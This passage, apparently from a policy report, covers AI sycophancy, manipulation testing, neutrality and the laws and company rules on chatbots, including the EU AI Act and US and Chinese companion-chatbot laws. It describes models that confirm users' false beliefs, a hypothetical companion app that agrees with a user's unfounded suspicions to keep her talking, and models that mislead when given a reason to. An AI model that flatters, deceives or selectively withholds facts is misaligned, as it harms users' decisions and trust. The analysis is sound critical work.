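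No later event will show whether fourteen was the right age for a child to get a phone, so nobody can calibrate the assistant's overall advice. But the assistant can give its confidence in particular claims, such as that phones reduce children's sleep, and say that the rest depends on what the family values.

Training against sycophancy addresses models' tendency to confirm users' false beliefs. Since Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was in place before preference training, developers could start by removing flattering replies from the example conversations. They could then reward models for holding a correct position under pressure. But if every user in the training set is wrong, models also learn to resist correction when the user is right.

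Suppose users challenge a model's answer 100 times and are right in 40 cases. A model that never gives way ends up correct in the other 60. A second model gives way in 36 of the 40 cases where the user is right and in 6 of the 60 where the user is wrong, so it ends up correct in 90. A test that included only mistaken users would rate the first model as perfect and the more accurate second model as 10 per cent sycophantic. Both training and tests therefore need to include users who are right. They also need a score for tone, because the accuracy instruction that Pulipaka and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash cut its sycophancy sharply but made it much colder.

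*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* describes an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States. Participants reported more openness to other views when a counterargument used evidence rather than emotion, and when its tone was respectful. Signalling a willingness to compromise made no significant difference. An assistant could therefore disagree with the father politely and show him the evidence, without pretending to compromise.

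### Tests for manipulation and even-handedness

One kind of manipulation test, used in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, gives a model a reason to mislead and records what it does. GPT-5.2 mostly resisted while several other models complied, so developers evidently have some control over this behaviour.

Checking claims one by one misses selective truth, as when the phone company's assistant describes only the five studies out of ten that favour waiting. In a better test, researchers would also ask users afterwards how many of the ten favoured waiting. Anyone who answered "nearly all" would have been misled. Such tests cost more because they need human participants, and researchers have to correct any false beliefs the tests cause.

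A simple way to test a model for even-handedness is to give it matching requests from opposite sides, such as the best case for waiting and the best case for buying. Evaluators then compare the quality of the arguments, the number of caveats and any refusals. They also need a standard for judging whether a view is stated fairly. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) offer one in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 1,200 people in Britain to give reasons for and against their own position on one of three divisive topics. A participant passed if people on the other side agreed with her version of their case at least as much as with versions written by their own supporters.

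Brand and colleagues tested people rather than AI, but the same standard would work for an assistant. For example, parents who had bought phones would rate the assistant's case for buying one alongside cases written by other such parents. Recruiting raters from every side is expensive, and a high rating shows only that supporters recognise the argument. A skilful case for a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, could also be rated highly.

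Current results on even-handedness depend on the task. The Swedish study of writing tasks found no overall party bias, while the *Washington Post* study of ChatGPT's answers found a clear lean to the left. Developers should therefore test a model's essays and its stated opinions separately, and report both results.

### Broader data, plural answers and the dispute over neutrality

Broader training data addresses entrenched bias at its source. Suppose again that parents are evenly split on waiting but 60 per cent of the text favours it. A developer could count each text on the other side 1.5 times to make the two sides equal (60 × 1 = 40 × 1.5). But the developer would need a survey of parents to know the true split. Where a language has little text besides state media, reweighting also means repeating the same few independent sources. Post-training can then reintroduce a slant.

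An assistant can instead show a range of views. It might give the father the main reasons for each choice, say which facts are disputed and explain which values support each one. This makes the assistant's own opinion less prominent, but the reply is longer, and a fringe view may seem more common than it is. The assistant may also understate or exaggerate the differences between other parents' views, because its description relies on the model's picture of the population.

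Adding a dissenting voice doesn't reliably improve decisions. *Who Does What?* reviews the roles people give language models and cites a study in which an AI devil's advocate had little effect on how well groups used AI advice. It also describes a system that lets a group member with a minority view share it privately with an AI, which then presents the view to the others as its own. This protects people who are afraid to speak, but it misrepresents who holds the view, and the rest of the group may think the AI reached it independently.

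Whether any answer can be neutral depends on what "neutral" means. It could mean giving no opinion, giving each side equal space, matching public opinion or following the evidence. In the example about phones, parents are evenly split, so giving equal space and matching public opinion might lead to the same answer. Giving equal space fails when one side is plainly false, and matching public opinion works badly in a single conversation. If 60 per cent of people favour a policy, a model that supports it in 60 per cent of its answers matches public opinion overall, but each user hears only one side.

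Each definition also requires developers to decide first which views count as sides, whose opinion to measure or which experts to trust. An assistant that argues for the consensus among economists may be following the evidence and still look partisan to users who reject it. No system can satisfy all these definitions at once, but a developer can state which one it uses for each kind of question, and outsiders can then test whether the model follows it.

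## Laws, company rules and professional standards

Most safeguards in design and testing are voluntary, and developers usually decide for themselves whether to state a definition of neutrality. Since 2025, a few of these safeguards have become legal duties. The strictest is the European Union's ban on manipulation, which applies only where serious harm is likely. Most of the others require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

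### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act includes a ban on manipulation and deception and another on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 February 2025, both have applied to companies that offer AI systems in the EU and organisations that use them, and they cover general chatbots as well as specialised products. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

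The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices* divide the ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
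- the resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a woman tells a companion app that her colleagues are plotting against her, which is false. The app agrees, because its developer trained it to keep conversations going and people talk longer when it agrees. She resigns after three months.

The developer meets the first condition by offering the app in the EU. The second is harder to establish. Open agreement could be deceptive, because the app is confirming something false, or manipulative, because it exploits her suspicion, but it isn't subliminal. The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation, but the European Commission reads it more broadly, to include manipulative techniques that a system learns from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. But the Commission excludes "merely incidental" manipulation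 if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It may also excuse ordinary factual errors if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

The app's agreement with users looks more than incidental, because the training rewarded long conversations. A developer that had tested for sycophancy and corrected any it found would have a better defence. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly, so a court could still require proof of intent.

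The third condition concerns behaviour, so a false belief that the woman never acted on would not meet it. She did resign, but she suspected her colleagues before she opened the app, so the authority would have to ask what she would have done without the app's encouragement. It would normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond, but it could assess her individually if the manipulation was tailored to her. It would need to show only that the app was likely to distort her decision. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues would help, but they would be weaker evidence because they did not include a neutral AI for comparison.

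For the fourth condition, the authority would consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm was, how many people it affected and how vulnerable they were. Losing a salary could qualify as significant financial harm. The developer must also have been able to foresee this kind of harm. The developer isn't responsible for causes outside its control, such as a bereavement it didn't know about.

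The ban probably covers the app if the developer's data showed that users were making serious decisions based on beliefs the app had confirmed, and the developer kept rewarding long conversations anyway. If the woman only became colder towards her colleagues and spent her evenings chatting, the ban probably doesn't apply, even though the app would have treated her the same way.

The second ban can apply even when a person's ability to make an informed decision is not impaired. But in the wording that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, it covers only the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It could apply if the woman were fifteen or had a long-term mental illness. The Commission says loneliness doesn't count because anyone can experience it. Someone who first becomes delusional while using a chatbot may not qualify either,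 since the Commission describes disability in terms of long-term impairments.

Neither ban is likely to help the father. The phone company hides its purpose, which lawful persuasion should not do, but buying a phone two years later is hardly a significant harm. EU consumer law suits his case better because it doesn't require significant harm, and a company can break it even with accurate information if the presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The bans also don't cover a slant that comes from training and shifts many people's opinions slightly without seriously harming any of them.

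### What Article 50 requires companies to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the same Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit that exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average person in the audience. One clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions isn't. The Commission expects further reminders where people may become attached to a chatbot, as with companion apps, or where the risk of being misled is higher, as with health or financial advice.

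Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now applies to old and new systems.

The father learns from the notice that he is talking to an AI, but not that a phone company is paying for its advice. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing that the adviser was an AI did not weaken persuasion, but disclosing that it was sponsored halved it. The European Commission says AI agents should also disclose who they act for. An agent that emailed the father for the phone company would have to name the company. It is less clear whether this covers an assistant that he opened himself but that a sponsor had secretly instructed.

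Organisations must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a qualified person has checked the substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Suppose the phone company publishes an AI-written report on its survey of simulated parents. A careful editor should notice that nobody interviewed any parents, but if a qualified editor checks the report and takes responsibility for it, it needs no label. Even with a label, readers could still assume that the parents were real, because the label would reveal only that an AI wrote the text. The duty doesn't apply when a chatbot makes a claim about most parents to a single user, because the company hasn't published the claim.

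### Companion chatbots in California, New York and China

Since 1 January 2026, a California law has bound anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the definition of a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law, the California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots*, lets people sue if a breach injures them and requires operators to report each year on their suicide-response procedures from July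 2027.

New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes similar duties to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of self-harm, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Users of any age must get a notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in long sessions, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

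Both laws focus on whether users know they are talking to a machine and whether they are in immediate danger. The woman who resigned probably knew her companion was an AI, and she was not suicidal. An operator could therefore send every reminder on time while its chatbot agreed with her each evening. California's law also excludes chatbots used only for customer service, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains. It would probably not cover a sales chatbot on the phone company's website.

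China has gone further in regulating how the chatbot itself behaves. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion* reports that five government agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. The December 2025 draft barred providers from making dependence or control over users' minds a design goal, prohibited "emotional traps" that led people into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. These draft provisions addressed the woman's case more directly than either American law does.

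The final measures are narrower. They cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer service and productivity tools, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, reports that the measures limit how models behave and make providers liable for breaches. They also aim to protect national security, according to the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A government can forbid a company to manipulate its users while requiring the company's models to follow official limits on political speech, so such rules offer little protection against a political slant that the state favours.

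### Enforcement so far

American states have relied mainly on older consumer law. On 14 October 2026, eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their core allegation is that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). They also accuse it of harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). No court has yet tested these allegations. By focusing on what OpenAI told the public, the states may avoid having to show that particular replies manipulated particular users.

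Several states also investigated Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The company filed for bankruptcy before the case could go further, and planned to sell its platform and its users' chats. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. In December 2026, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction, subject to court approval, and that it would not transfer the data of users under 18.

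A buyer of years of private chat records could build a detailed model of each user's fears and convictions. The companion laws mostly cover what a chatbot does during a conversation, so privacy law has to protect the records afterwards. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly for processing personal data without a proper legal basis.

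### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

The United States has no general federal law on the opinions that AI systems express, but an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

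The order binds agencies directly and companies only through those contracts, so it doesn't cover the assistant on the father's phone. It could still affect him if a developer trained one model for both government and the public. The order also doesn't cover persuasion unrelated to ideology, such as advice slanted towards a sponsor.

The order's idea of neutrality is contestable. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and names no comparable example from the political right. A company could satisfy a buyer who shares that view and still fail the test of even-handedness in which people on each side judge how the model presents their case. Disclosure may be the most useful part of the policy, because buyers can check a company's instructions and tests if the company has to document them.

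### What the companies ask of their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company must consider extra protection. The table compares the Model Spec as of late 2025, the constitution of January 2026 and the framework of September 2025.

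| | Model Spec | Constitution | Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by hiding facts or emphasising them selectively | The model may change minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and must not exploit psychological weaknesses | Google tests whether a model could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm on a large scale |
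| Stating opinions | Objective by default, with the main views on contested questions | By default, the model keeps its opinions on divisive political issues to itself | No rule |
| Users' own reasoning | The model should help users reach their own conclusions and avoid sycophancy | The model should protect users' independent thinking and avoid fostering unhealthy reliance | No rule |

Anthropic also gives a reason that applies to entrenched bias: a model talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution's honesty rules cover only what the model sincerely asserts, so it may still write a one-sided essay on request. A phone company could use it to write advertisements, but not to pressure the father with a false deadline.

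These documents state aims that a model may not meet. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released a sycophantic GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. Companies can also rewrite their rules at any time. But when a rule is published, outsiders can show that a model has broken it, and a regulator may be able to treat the rule as a promise to consumers.

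OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI tracked it alongside risks such as cyberattacks in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023. It dropped persuasion from the April 2025 revision and said it would deal with it through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies have signed, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess.

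OpenAI's decision fits the evidence that reach matters, since a test of the model alone can't measure reach. But a developer that stops measuring persuasion may not notice when a new model becomes much better at it. Google's threshold wouldn't cover a model that badly misled a few vulnerable users but didn't cause severe harm on a large scale.

### Standards for reporting synthetic surveys

Professional codes deal most directly with simulated public opinion. The pollsters' association AAPOR requires its members to disclose who paid for a survey, who was interviewed and how. An honest description of the phone company's survey would therefore have to state that a language model generated the answers and that no parents were interviewed. AAPOR's proposed framework for disclosing AI use specifically covers such cases.

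ESOMAR, the international association for market research, shares a code of conduct with the International Chamber of Commerce. The 2025 revision extended the code's principles of transparency and human oversight to AI and synthetic data. ESOMAR also publishes twenty questions for buyers of AI-based research, including where a supplier's data came from and how the supplier checks the results.

A firm that polls simulated people can easily mislead readers with a margin of error, even if it discloses its method. For a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin is about 3 percentage points. The firm could apply the same formula to 1,000 simulated parents, but the result would leave out the model's mistakes, which all the simulated parents share. A more informative report would say how far the simulated answers typically were from real people's answers to similar questions.

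The codes bind only researchers who have accepted them. AAPOR can publicly criticise a member, as it has done with pollsters who would not explain their methods, but it can't fine a phone company. The codes also don't cover an AI assistant that repeats a simulated figure without the label identifying it as simulated.

### Free speech and the problem of proof

A law against manipulation gives officials some power to decide which arguments are acceptable. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most persuasion, including much that is emotional or one-sided, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that it also protects some deliberate lies. A law that banned chatbots from agreeing with false beliefs would require the state to decide which beliefs are false. Companies might respond by making their assistants avoid religion, politics and disputed science altogether. That would hurt users,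 who have an interest in hearing arguments that a government dislikes.

This objection is strongest against rules on opinions and weakest against rules on fraud, which American law has long punished. Rules can also require disclosure that a speaker is an AI, or of who is paying for its advice, without restricting what it argues, but courts can strike down disclosure rules that are too burdensome or controversial. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could rule.

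European law allows more restrictions if they are proportionate. The European Union defends its new bans on sexual images as "closely tailored" because the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and systems intended for other purposes need only reasonable safeguards. The ban on manipulation has vaguer limits. It requires significant harm, which protects much ordinary persuasion but also gives authorities more to prove.

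Intent is hard to prove when a model has learned a habit that nobody asked for. Internal test results, complaints and decisions about what to reward in training would be better evidence than the chatbot's account of its motives. The EU's ban partly avoids this problem by covering effects as well as aims, and American consumer law often does not require proof that a company meant to deceive.

Harm to any one user can be hard to prove even when a chatbot's overall effect is large. Suppose 100,000 people with false suspicions about their colleagues use a neutral chatbot, and 2,000 of them resign. Another 100,000 similar people use one that agrees with them, and 3,000 resign. If the agreeable chatbot stopped nobody from resigning, it caused 1,000 of those resignations. But each of the 3,000 has only a one-in-three chance of having resigned because of it, so a user who sued alone might lose because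 she couldn't show that it probably caused her loss. A regulator with access to the company's records could show the harm to the whole group.
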